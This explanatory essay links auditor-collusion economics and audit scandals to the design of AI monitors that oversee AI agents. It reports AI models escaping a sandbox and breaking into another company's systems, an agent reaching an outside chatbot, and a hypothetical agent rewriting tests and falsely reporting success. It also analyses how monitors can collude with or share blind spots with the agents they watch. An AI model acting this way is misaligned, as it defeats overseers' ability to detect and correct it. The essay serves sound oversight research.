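# What auditor independence and algorithmic price collusion teach about AI systems that monitor other AI systems

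## The problem of a watcher who sides with the watched

Many kinds of oversight involve three parties. A principal has a stake in some work but cannot inspect it, a second party does the work, and a third watches the second and reports to the principal. Financial audits, bank examinations and factory inspections all work this way. AI developers now use this arrangement too, with one AI model doing the work and another watching it. All of these arrangements have the same weakness, which is that the principal sees the work mainly through the watcher's reports. A watcher who found a problem and left it out sends the same report as one who found nothing. Collusion is when the watcher and the watched act together against the principal, with or without an agreement.

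In a company audit the principals are the shareholders. Managers run the business and draw up its accounts, and an outside accountant examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Suppose the managers have counted some of next year's sales in this year's revenue. The shareholders will hear of it only if the accountant notices the early sales and is willing to report them. The accountant may not be willing, because he or she works alongside the managers for weeks, rarely meets a shareholder, and may want the managers' goodwill later on. Lawmakers have acted on that last concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the United States senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

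The AI version starts with a language model, a neural network that has learned from text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning in a long "chain of thought" before they answer. The same method can train far simpler programs, including ones that set prices.

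A language model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files. A developer might ask a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent might instead rewrite the tests so that the program passes, then report the job as done. The evidence is in the transcript, the log of the agent's activity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a transcript as containing the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. A second model, the AI monitor, reads the transcript and flags anything that looks wrong. The developer corresponds to the shareholders and the monitor to the accountant.

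### How developers arrange the watching

There are far too many transcripts for people to read themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the investigators faced about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an unsanctioned message board with some 1.2 million file fragments. METR gave much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them. The paper says it remained unclear at the end how the investigators could know that their AI was telling them the truth about the other AI.

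Monitors read agents' everyday internal work continuously. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent, meaning one of the most capable available, to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and say that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps an accountant checking the books of a bookkeeper they trained with, though the two models are even more alike if they are near copies.

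*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out the usual arrangement, which works as a funnel. Monitors read transcripts and flag the suspicious ones. Later filters may discard some of the flags. Human reviewers examine the rest, judge whether the behaviour is concerning, and decide what to do. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and keep the strong ones for riskier activity, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes another design, in which a single frontier model covers almost all internal coding traffic and most of the rest is in custom or local set-ups.

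Most of this reading happens offline, after the agent has acted. A company can restate its accounts after an annual audit, but an agent may already have attacked a server by the time anyone looks. Some monitors therefore work in real time. Anthropic built one after its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the monitor looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

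Review after the fact can still be quick. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Someone stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so nearly all of the delay came once human review had begun.

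A monitor can only flag what reaches it, and developers have found unexpected gaps in what their monitors cover. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Yet according to Charnock and colleagues, its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover evaluations of that sort. Anthropic had a similar gap, because it watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

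The people who review a monitor's flags can fail too. Anthropic also runs automated checks on its training environments, the practice tasks that its models attempt during reinforcement learning. It found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed flags as false positives when the checks had correctly identified flawed environments, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

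### How developers test their monitors

Counting what a monitor catches in ordinary use is a poor test, because nobody knows how much it missed. Anthropic and OpenAI instead test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might do in real work. The developer then checks whether the monitor flags them.

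The published results look fairly good at first. Charnock and colleagues cite catch rates above 80 percent at Anthropic and a report from OpenAI that its monitors escalate problems better than employees do. They also cite a METR finding that average catch rates rose from 52 to 80 percent when monitors had access to the agent's reasoning, so a catch rate depends a good deal on what the monitor can read. METR (2026) has been developing a somewhat different prototype test, which measures whether monitors catch agents doing side tasks.

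GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot determine from public information how effective offline monitoring is overall at either Anthropic or OpenAI, and it knew of no other developer that had published anything on the subject. Anthropic reports the share of synthetic attacks that monitors flag, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass through the later filters and reach a person.

This omission matters more than it might seem to, because losses multiply from stage to stage. Write *c* for the share of attacks that happen where a monitor is running, *m* for the share of those that the monitor flags, *f* for the share of flagged attacks that survive the filters, and *r* for the share of the survivors that reviewers recognise and escalate. Then the share of all attacks that the developer ends up acting on is

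*c* × *m* × *f* × *r*

If the four values were 0.95, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which are invented but unremarkable, their product would be about 0.55. A developer could then truthfully publish a catch rate of 80 percent while acting on little more than half of the attacks. Anthropic's real values for the later stages may be much better, but Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review stages. It also occasionally changes its filters without measuring how many true cases the new version misses.

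OpenAI's evidence has a different flaw. Its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that employees may notice only the obvious cases, so the monitor could still miss most of the subtle ones.

GovAI wants companies to publish the missing terms: the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. Finally, it recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned agent would make, since the fractions are only informative if they do. This is probably the hardest recommendation to satisfy, because developers have few real attacks to compare them with.

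### Why a watcher stays silent

Suppose an agent did something harmful and the monitor, which had the whole transcript, didn't flag it. The agent may have tricked the monitor by falsifying the record, much as managers might forge invoices to deceive an auditor. In that case both the watcher and the principal were deceived, and the principal needs better evidence. But a watcher can also fail when it has good evidence, in at least three ways.

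One way a watcher comes to side with the watched is through a bargain. Managers offer the accountant money or a future job, or threaten to take their business elsewhere, and the accountant decides that silence is worth more than an honest report. Persuasion also counts as a bargain when it gives the watcher a reason to keep quiet, such as sympathy for managers who would lose their posts. Economists model the bargain as a side contract between watcher and watched, and the principal can try to change its terms by paying more for faults found or punishing concealment. The principal can also make the promised reward hard to deliver, as the one-year wait does for job offers. All of these remedies need a watcher that wants something, and the prospect of a job at the client won't sway a program that has no use for one.

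A watcher can also learn to go along with the watched without being offered anything. An accountant who has had the same client for years may have found that meetings go more smoothly when doubtful items pass than when awkward questions come up, and may come to see the accounts much as the managers do. This drift is called capture. Pricing algorithms are a starker example. In experiments, they have learned by trial and error to keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

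An AI monitor is most likely to pick up such a habit in training. A developer might train its monitor by reinforcement learning, using reviewers' verdicts as the score. If busy reviewers dismiss many correct flags, the monitor will learn to flag less. Every agent it watches then benefits without any agreement, so a penalty for secret agreements would not help. The developer has to change what the training rewards or break up the pairing in which the habit formed. Whether such a monitor has interests depends partly on what "interests" means, but the habit can persist even if the monitor doesn't want anything.

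A watcher may also fail to report a fault because it does not see it. If an accountant and a bookkeeper both learned the same wrong rule for recording leases, the accountant will approve the bookkeeper's wrong entries in good faith. Two copies of one model could share a mistake in the same way. Whatever led the agent to treat a dangerous command as safe may lead the monitor to treat it as safe too. This tendency of two checkers to fail on the same cases is called correlated error. It is not collusion, but the principal still doesn't learn of the fault. Better pay might make a human watcher look more closely, but the watcher will still miss the error if they apply the wrong rule. The principal needs a watcher that differs from the watched, for instance in its training or information.

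These remedies can conflict. A developer that worries about bargains may prefer a monitor built from its own model, because it knows how that model was made and trusts it more than an outsider's. But that choice makes shared mistakes more likely.

Changing whose work a watcher checks can help show why it misses a fault. If it misses the fault in anybody's work, it probably has a blind spot. If it reports the fault in a stranger's work but not in its usual partner's, a bargain or a learned habit is more likely, and the principal then has to ask what the watcher stood to gain. monika_j and Hobbhahn list trust in the monitors as a claim to test separately from their capability. Synthetic attacks, as GovAI describes them, mostly test capability, because a constructed transcript has no agent behind it that could make an offer and no history with the monitor. These attacks can also fail to reveal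 blind spots if a developer has the monitor's own model write them, since that model may leave out cases the monitor would fail to recognise.

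## The economics of a supervisor who can be bought

A bargain is the easiest cause of a supervisor's silence to model mathematically, because both sides can put a price on that silence. Jean Tirole modeled such a bargain in 1986 in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In *Collusion et information asymétrique*, a survey of the research that followed, Laffont (1997) writes that work on collusion before Tirole's had not worked out the principal's best response to it.

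Tirole's model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor whom the principal can hire to watch the agent. The agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as what the work costs. For example, filling a factory owner's order might cost the manager either 400 or 500, depending on the state of the machines. The manager may refuse an offer of 400, so the owner pays 500, and a manager whose machines are in good order keeps the extra 100. Economists call this gain an informational rent, because the manager earns it only by knowing more than the owner.

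The supervisor inspects the machines and, with some probability, finds proof that the cost is low. Otherwise the supervisor finds nothing. The supervisor can show the proof to the owner or hide it, but can't forge it. Because inspections sometimes fail, a supervisor who has proof can claim to have found none, and the owner can't be sure that this is a lie.

The owner first commits to what the supervisor will earn for each possible report. The supervisor then inspects, and the manager knows whether the inspection succeeded. The supervisor and manager strike a side deal only after this, when both know exactly what there is to hide, and then the supervisor reports. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added an earlier kind of deal, in which the manager pays the supervisor not to inspect. They found that the owner can ignore this kind if inspections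 are cheap and likely to succeed.

Tirole showed that the owner gains nothing by tolerating bribery. For any contract under which the supervisor takes bribes, the owner can write another that pays the supervisor directly and leaves the owner at least as well off. So the owner only has to consider contracts that make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence.

### The no-bribe condition

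Let *G* be the manager's gain from the supervisor's silence, which is 100 in the factory example. The manager would pay up to *G* for that silence, but not all of it would reach the supervisor. Secret payments cost something to arrange, and a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the manager. Let *k* be the share that reaches the supervisor. The largest possible bribe is worth *kG* to the supervisor, who has no reason to take it if the reward *w* for reporting is at least *kG*. Laffont writes this condition as a payment of at least the stake divided by the transaction cost of colluding, so *k* is one over that cost.

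Now let the owner order a second inspection with probability *q* whenever the supervisor reports nothing. If the second inspection exposes the concealment, the supervisor suffers a penalty *F* but keeps the bribe. Silence is then worth *kG* − *qF* on average. The supervisor does at least as well by reporting if *w* ≥ *kG* − *qF*, or

*w* + *qF* ≥ *kG*

With *G* = 100 and *k* = 0.6, the bribe is worth up to 60 to the supervisor, so without a second check the reward must be 60. The owner recovers 100 and pays the supervisor 60 of it. With a second check where *q* = 0.2 and *F* = 200, the expected penalty is 40, so a reward of 20 is enough. The reward can be smaller still if the manager would lose the 100 on detection. The manager then has only an 80 percent chance of keeping the money and would offer at most 80, which is worth 48 to the supervisor, so a reward of 8 is enough.

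But second inspections cost money. Compared with paying the full 60, the owner saves 40 each time the supervisor reports proof, but pays for a second inspection after one in five reports of finding nothing. If the supervisor finds proof in one inspection out of ten, this saving averages 4 per inspection, so second inspections are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 22.

Laffont concludes from the condition that the principal can pay the supervisor more, reduce the stakes, or make collusion harder to arrange. All of these options have drawbacks. If *k* is 1, the owner has to match the manager's whole 100 and ends up no better off than without a supervisor. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme because the auditor collects everything the manager would have kept. A large reward would also be dangerous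 if supervisors could earn it by forging evidence against an honest manager. Kofman and Lawarrée exclude that case by assuming that a supervisor needs the agent's help to falsify anything.

Reducing *G* means leaving the agent with less to hide. Laffont and Tirole studied this for regulated firms. A firm that keeps most of what it saves has a large gain to protect, so a regulator worried about collusion should let it keep less. The firm then puts less effort into cutting costs.

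The value of *k* can depend on who supervises whom. Laffont and Meleu modelled two agents who supervise each other. When both have something to hide, they can agree not to report each other, and Laffont remarks that a single phone call is enough to arrange this. When only one has something to hide, that agent has to buy the other's silence and risk exposure. The principal may therefore do better to ignore one agent's reports, so that the two can't trade silence.

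Punishing the agent more heavily can backfire. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a manager who faces a harsher punishment will offer a larger bribe to avoid it. In the condition above, the punishment adds to *G*. Suppose the manager, if exposed, also loses a job worth 50 to them. Then *G* is 150, and without second checks the reward must rise from 60 to 90. The owner makes no money from the dismissal and now pays 90 to recover 100. Kofman and Lawarrée found that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and audits are free.

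### What the supervisor stands to lose

Fines on a supervisor are limited by what the supervisor owns. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed using the loss of the job as a penalty. If a government pays its enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, dismissal costs them the difference for every year they would have stayed. An inspector who earns 20 a year more than the next best job pays, with ten years to go, would lose 200 if we ignore interest. This loss is *F* in the worked example.

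High pay does little without some chance of detection, since the expected penalty is *F* multiplied by *q*. It also deters less as the inspector nears the end of a career. In the final year, the same inspector has 20 to lose, so the expected penalty falls from 40 to 4 and the reward must rise to 56. A pension that the inspector forfeits on dismissal would restore some of the lost penalty.

The public does not necessarily bear the cost of the high wages, because in Becker and Stigler's scheme the government recovers it by charging enforcers a fee when they take the job. Becker and Stigler also proposed making enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation, which raises *w* instead of *F*.

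### Who checks the supervisor

So far the second check has been perfectly honest, like the external auditor in Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model. The shareholders in that model have an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. They send in the external auditor at random. According to Laffont, the external auditor is useful despite being less well informed. In the no-bribe condition, *q* is the chance of an external audit multiplied by the chance that it finds what the internal auditor hid. An external auditor who finds half of the concealed cases would have to follow up 40 percent of the internal auditor's empty reports to bring *q* to 0.2. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, later used random repeat checks.

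The shareholders must also carry out their threat of external audits. If the threat works, the internal auditor reports honestly and the external audits find nothing, so the shareholders are tempted to stop paying for them. An internal auditor who expects them to stop can take the bribe. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied principals who can't commit in advance to auditing. They found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be totally useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud, and that in their model this creates a demand for independent external audits.

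Sometimes no incorruptible outsider is available. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 paper gives the example of the US tax service, which could not release tax returns outside the Treasury and so could hardly let outsiders investigate bribery among its staff. Their answer was to make two corruptible supervisors check each other. The principal sends both at once and compares their reports. If one reports the truth and the other conceals it, the truthful one earns a reward and the liar suffers a penalty. The manager has 100 to protect and so can offer each supervisor at most 50. With a reward of 60 and a penalty of 60, the supervisors receive the following on top of their wages, with A's amount first:

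| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| **A stays silent** | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A is better off reporting, and the same goes for B. Both therefore tell the truth, and the owner recovers the 100 without paying a reward. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and miss an outcome that both would prefer. Here the owner benefits from A and B's failure to cooperate. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the owner has to stop the supervisors from talking to each other, and that the supervisors are more likely to collude if the game repeats.

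The scheme also doubles the cost of supervision. Kofman and Lawarrée therefore asked whether the principal could send the second supervisor only some of the time, after the first reports nothing, without telling either of them who went first. This works if each supervisor believes that the other is honest, because a large enough *F* makes up for a small *q*, as the no-bribe condition suggests. But if each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be exposed, and the size of the penalty stops mattering. With *q* = 0.2 and a reward of 100 for exposing a colleague, their formulas imply that a supervisor would accept any bribe above about 17, while the manager could afford about 83 for each. Kofman and Lawarrée expect the corrupt outcome to prevail, because the manager and both supervisors prefer it.

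Their solution is for the principal to tell some of the second supervisors, chosen at random, that they are second. A supervisor who knows this and finds proof also knows that the first supervisor hid it. He or she can collect the reward for reporting this, and won't stay silent for less. The manager can't tell which supervisors know, so any bribe is a gamble. If the principal informs half of the second supervisors and offers a reward of 95, the formulas give a required penalty of just over 805, which is large, but no penalty would have been enough without the tip-off.

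### When preventing collusion costs nothing

The factory owner always gives something up to keep the supervisor honest, but principals in some other settings don't have to. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* considers a supervisor who monitors the agent's effort rather than a hidden fact about costs. If the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. This is probably because an agent who expects idleness to be reported honestly doesn't idle, so the principal never has to pay the supervisor the promised reward for reporting it. By contrast, promising a reward doesn't change whether the production cost is low, so the owner pays each time the supervisor proves that it is. Kessler concludes that principals do better to monitor actions than to audit private information. This would be mildly good news for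 AI developers, whose monitors mostly check what agents did.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort changed a different part of Tirole's model, in which the manager and supervisor both know the facts when they bargain. Their 1997 paper, *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, lets the parties collude while each still has private information. Two people who can't verify each other's claims may struggle to agree on who owes what, and this hinders collusion without any effort by the principal.

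How much collusion costs the principal depends partly on the contracts available. *Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) finds that collusion is not an issue in a centralised organisation if agents can communicate with the principal without limit. Limits on communication can force the principal to offer every agent the same terms. The terms needed to persuade each agent to take part may then conflict with those needed to prevent collusion, at a cost to the principal. The paper proposes that the principal contract with one agent and let that agent contract with the other. This treats the two agents differently from the start, which removes or reduces the conflict.

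The cost also depends on how closely the agents' information is correlated. Suppose a principal asks two agents what a shared project is worth to them, and their true answers tend to be similar. If the agents can't collude, the principal can compare the answers and penalise mismatches. Crémer and McLean showed that even a slight correlation generally lets the principal recover the agents' whole informational rent this way. Laffont finds this paradoxical, since the agents who know each other best would be the easiest to exploit.

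Collusion removes the paradox, because agents who know each other well can also match their lies. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) showed that collusion then leaves the principal worse off. As the correlation shrinks towards zero, this extra cost disappears and only the ordinary cost of private information remains. When the correlation is nearly perfect, the result depends on whether the agents know each other's information when they make their deal. If they do, the principal faces large distortions, such as having to treat different cases alike. If they don't, the principal can get close to the outcome possible with full information. An AI monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches might well leave the principal facing the large distortions, if it could bargain at all.

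### What the model takes for granted

Tirole made some of his assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. He allowed only one supervisor and one agent, so that no smaller groups could form, and only two types of agent. He also gave the supervisor the bargaining power. Economists can relax these assumptions at the price of more algebra. The no-bribe condition also rests on four assumptions about what the supervisor is like, which are harder to do without:

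- **The supervisor values transfers.** Rewards and bribes both work only on someone who wants money or what it buys. A supervisor who wanted neither would turn down every bribe, but the principal couldn't use a reward to encourage closer attention either.
- **The supervisor fears loss.** Otherwise *F* is zero however harsh the penalty looks on paper. Tirole also assumed that the supervisor can lose only a limited amount, which is why the principal has to offer a reward and can't rely on threats alone.
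- **The supervisor persists over time.** The second check comes after the bribe, so the penalty has to fall on the same party that took the money. Becker and Stigler's high wages deter only someone who expects to be in the job next year.
- **The supervisor can make a side deal that holds without a court.** A manager who pays first may see the supervisor report anyway and collect the reward as well. If the supervisor keeps quiet first, the manager can refuse to pay, and neither can sue. Tirole simply assumed that the deal holds. Laffont calls this kind of assumption a static shortcut, and thinks that only a model of repeated dealings, in which the parties have reputations to keep, could fully justify it.

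The last two assumptions are linked because repeated dealings help both the principal and the colluders. A supervisor who stays for ten years has a good job to lose, but also has time to learn which managers keep their word. If the owner replaces the supervisor every year, side deals become harder to trust, but the penalty in the example drops from 200 to 20. A monitor that starts each transcript with no memory of the last one may have no future pay to lose and no partner it has learned to trust.

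## How human auditors come to side with their clients

Auditors have a lot of future pay to lose, and their client, the company they audit, controls much of it. When Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein published *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in 1997, the managers of American companies hired and paid their own auditors and could dismiss them at will. Competition had also made clients harder to replace. Some accounting firms charged less than an audit cost them for the first year or two, so they had to keep the client for several more years to make money. Firms often forced partners who brought in too little revenue to retire.

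Audit firms also sold tax advice and consulting to the companies they audited, often at a much higher profit than the audit itself. This gave managers an easy way to reward a lenient auditor. Unlike the secret bribes in Tirole's model, a consulting contract is legal and openly invoiced, so little of its value is lost in the transfer. Managers don't have to say that the contract depends on leniency, because the firm knows the client can take its business elsewhere next year.

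### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing in 2000. Andersen had also earned millions of dollars helping to design some of the off-the-books structures that made Enron's finances look better than they were, so its auditors had to judge their own colleagues' work.

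Andersen's staff had noticed problems. The firm briefed Enron's board on high-risk areas of the accounting, and the Subcommittee found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk practices, but the directors said that Andersen had never told them of its many concerns. In February 2001 Andersen decided to keep Enron as a client, and CNN (2002) reported that an internal e-mail listed $100 million in possible fees as a primary consideration. A month later, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron audit. Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, told the Senate hearing that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that auditors who did "would not last very long."

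Andersen appears to have been lenient to keep a client's business, although one case can't show how much the fees mattered. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, spoke of a balance between knowing a client well and getting too close. CNN quoted him as saying he didn't know whether the firm had gotten too close.

### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies offer better evidence, because they have rated large numbers of bonds under different payment arrangements. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors rely on the grade. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it made the same switch. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

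*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The paper estimates that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more need of a better rating.

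A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers came to predict default better and earlier, relative to those paid by investors, and it interprets the higher ratings as more informative. That could be right, since issuers who pay may also share more information. But better information wouldn't obviously favour the bonds with the highest fees, so the agencies probably both had better information and favoured issuers who paid them more.

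Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two teams at one credit rating agency. A CDO, or collateralized debt obligation, is a pool of debts sold to investors in slices. Holders of the top slice lose money last, so they are safe as long as the debts don't all go bad together. The agency's ratings team assigned the original grade and dealt with the banks selling the CDO. A surveillance team monitored it afterward and had less reason to please anyone. Both teams used the same valuation model, but each supplied its own figures for the debts' quality and how strongly their defaults were correlated.

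The sample was 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, each with a surveillance report within 180 days of the rating. On average, the surveillance team's correlation figure was 14.9 percent higher than the one used for the rating. The team rated the debts at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of the CDOs and at least one notch better in only 9.9 percent. It was also more accurate, since the CDOs whose correlation figures it had raised most were more likely to be downgraded later. Griffin and Tang found that neither changes in the pools between the two reports nor the 2007 mortgage crisis explained the gap.

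About one CDO in five had a slice with the top grade, AAA, that failed the agency's own test for that grade, according to the surveillance team's figures. The agency does not seem to have acted on these figures. The data can't show whether the ratings analysts knowingly shaded their assumptions or believed them. The agency's inaction is harder to explain innocently, because by then it had the less favorable figures from its own staff.

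A second rating did not protect investors. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. The agencies often disagreed widely about a CDO's risks, yet the AAA slices they approved were typically identical in size. This is consistent with each agency adjusting its results to keep up with the other. A second watcher may add very little when the same client pays both and can drop either.

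### The argument from reputation

Many economists doubt that fees corrupt large audit firms. DeAngelo argued in 1981 that an auditor has a reason to favour a client it wants to keep, but that a firm with many clients has a stronger reason not to. If it is caught approving false accounts for one client, it may lose the fees from the others, so those fees act as a kind of bond.

Suppose each client is worth 1 a year to its auditor, false accounts come to light 2 percent of the time, and an exposed auditor loses half of its other clients. If an auditor approves false accounts to keep one client, its expected loss is 0.04 if it has five clients and 5 if it has 501. In the no-bribe condition of the previous section, the larger firm has a much larger *F*. Berardino made a similar point after the bankruptcy, when he said that Enron had brought in a fraction of 1 percent of Andersen's fees.

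However, local offices write the audit reports, and a client that hardly matters to the firm can matter a great deal to its office. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated that no client of a Big Five firm accounted for as much as 0.2 percent of the sales that the firm audited nationally. The average client accounted for about 8 percent of the sales that its local office audited. An office that loses a big client may have to cut staff and partners' pay.

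Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices were more lenient towards their most important clients. They looked at going-concern reports, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings and often change auditors after receiving one. Auditors gave a warning to 224 of 2,439 American companies in financial difficulty in 1996. Clients that were large relative to the office auditing them were more likely to receive one, which is the opposite of what fee dependence would produce. Auditors also allowed these clients less freedom in the accounting estimates that managers can use to adjust profits. Reynolds and Francis attribute this strictness to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which are worse when a prominent client fails.

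Studies of consulting fees have been similarly reassuring on the whole. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant association between going-concern opinions and fees of any kind, including those for non-audit work. In Australia, however, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange (2022) found that auditors who earned more from non-audit work gave distressed clients fewer warnings. These auditors may have been lenient, or they may have raised fewer false alarms because they knew their clients better. The profession has long argued that consulting teaches auditors about a client's business.

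These results are fairly good evidence that auditors don't routinely go easier on their most valuable clients, but much weaker evidence that auditors are impartial, because the studies compare clients with one another. Reynolds and Francis assume that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients. If auditors lean slightly towards every company that hires them, large and small clients will look alike and the studies won't detect the bias. Andersen had as much to lose as any firm, but its reputation didn't save it. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm had closed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

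### How an honest auditor can misjudge

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought that auditors very rarely collude with clients deliberately. They argued that bias usually enters while the auditor is still making a judgement, whereas they thought most people who worry about auditor independence picture an auditor who reaches an unbiased judgement and is then tempted to misreport it. Accounting standards leave a lot open, such as what an asset with no market price is worth, and someone who would like the client to be right will tend to find the client's arguments stronger. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that even the most honest and meticulous auditors can unintentionally distort a company's numbers in this way.

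Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the papers from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and assigned each participant to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. Before negotiating a settlement, the participants predicted what a judge had awarded. The other side would not see these predictions, so there was no point in exaggerating. The plaintiffs still predicted much higher awards than the defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

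The researchers then tried to remove the bias. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. After the researchers described the bias to participants and tested their understanding of it, participants expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. They had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one case, a chain of sports shops had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees, $1.28 million, as income for the current year. The auditors had to decide whether the company's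 accounting was acceptable and what the right figure would be.

Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into the company. The cases were otherwise meant to be identical, and no money depended on the answers. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor (*p* = 0.037). Their own valuations also favoured the company somewhat more, but that difference was not statistically significant. Approval did not depend on how long they had been auditors.

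The effect is modest, but the manipulation was also weak. No real client was waiting for an answer, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also just come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, so they had more reason than most to be careful. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, the 2002 article describes a test with 139 auditors and five cases, so the two publications probably report the same experiment.

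In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to be accurate. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion on the price. Each then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

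Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains and some the chance of future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues take this to mean that working for someone affects judgement more than money does. They may be right, but each combination of role and payment had only about nine advisers, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of money. The advisers may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that this wish would probably affect working professionals even more.

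### Regulators who adopt an industry's outlook

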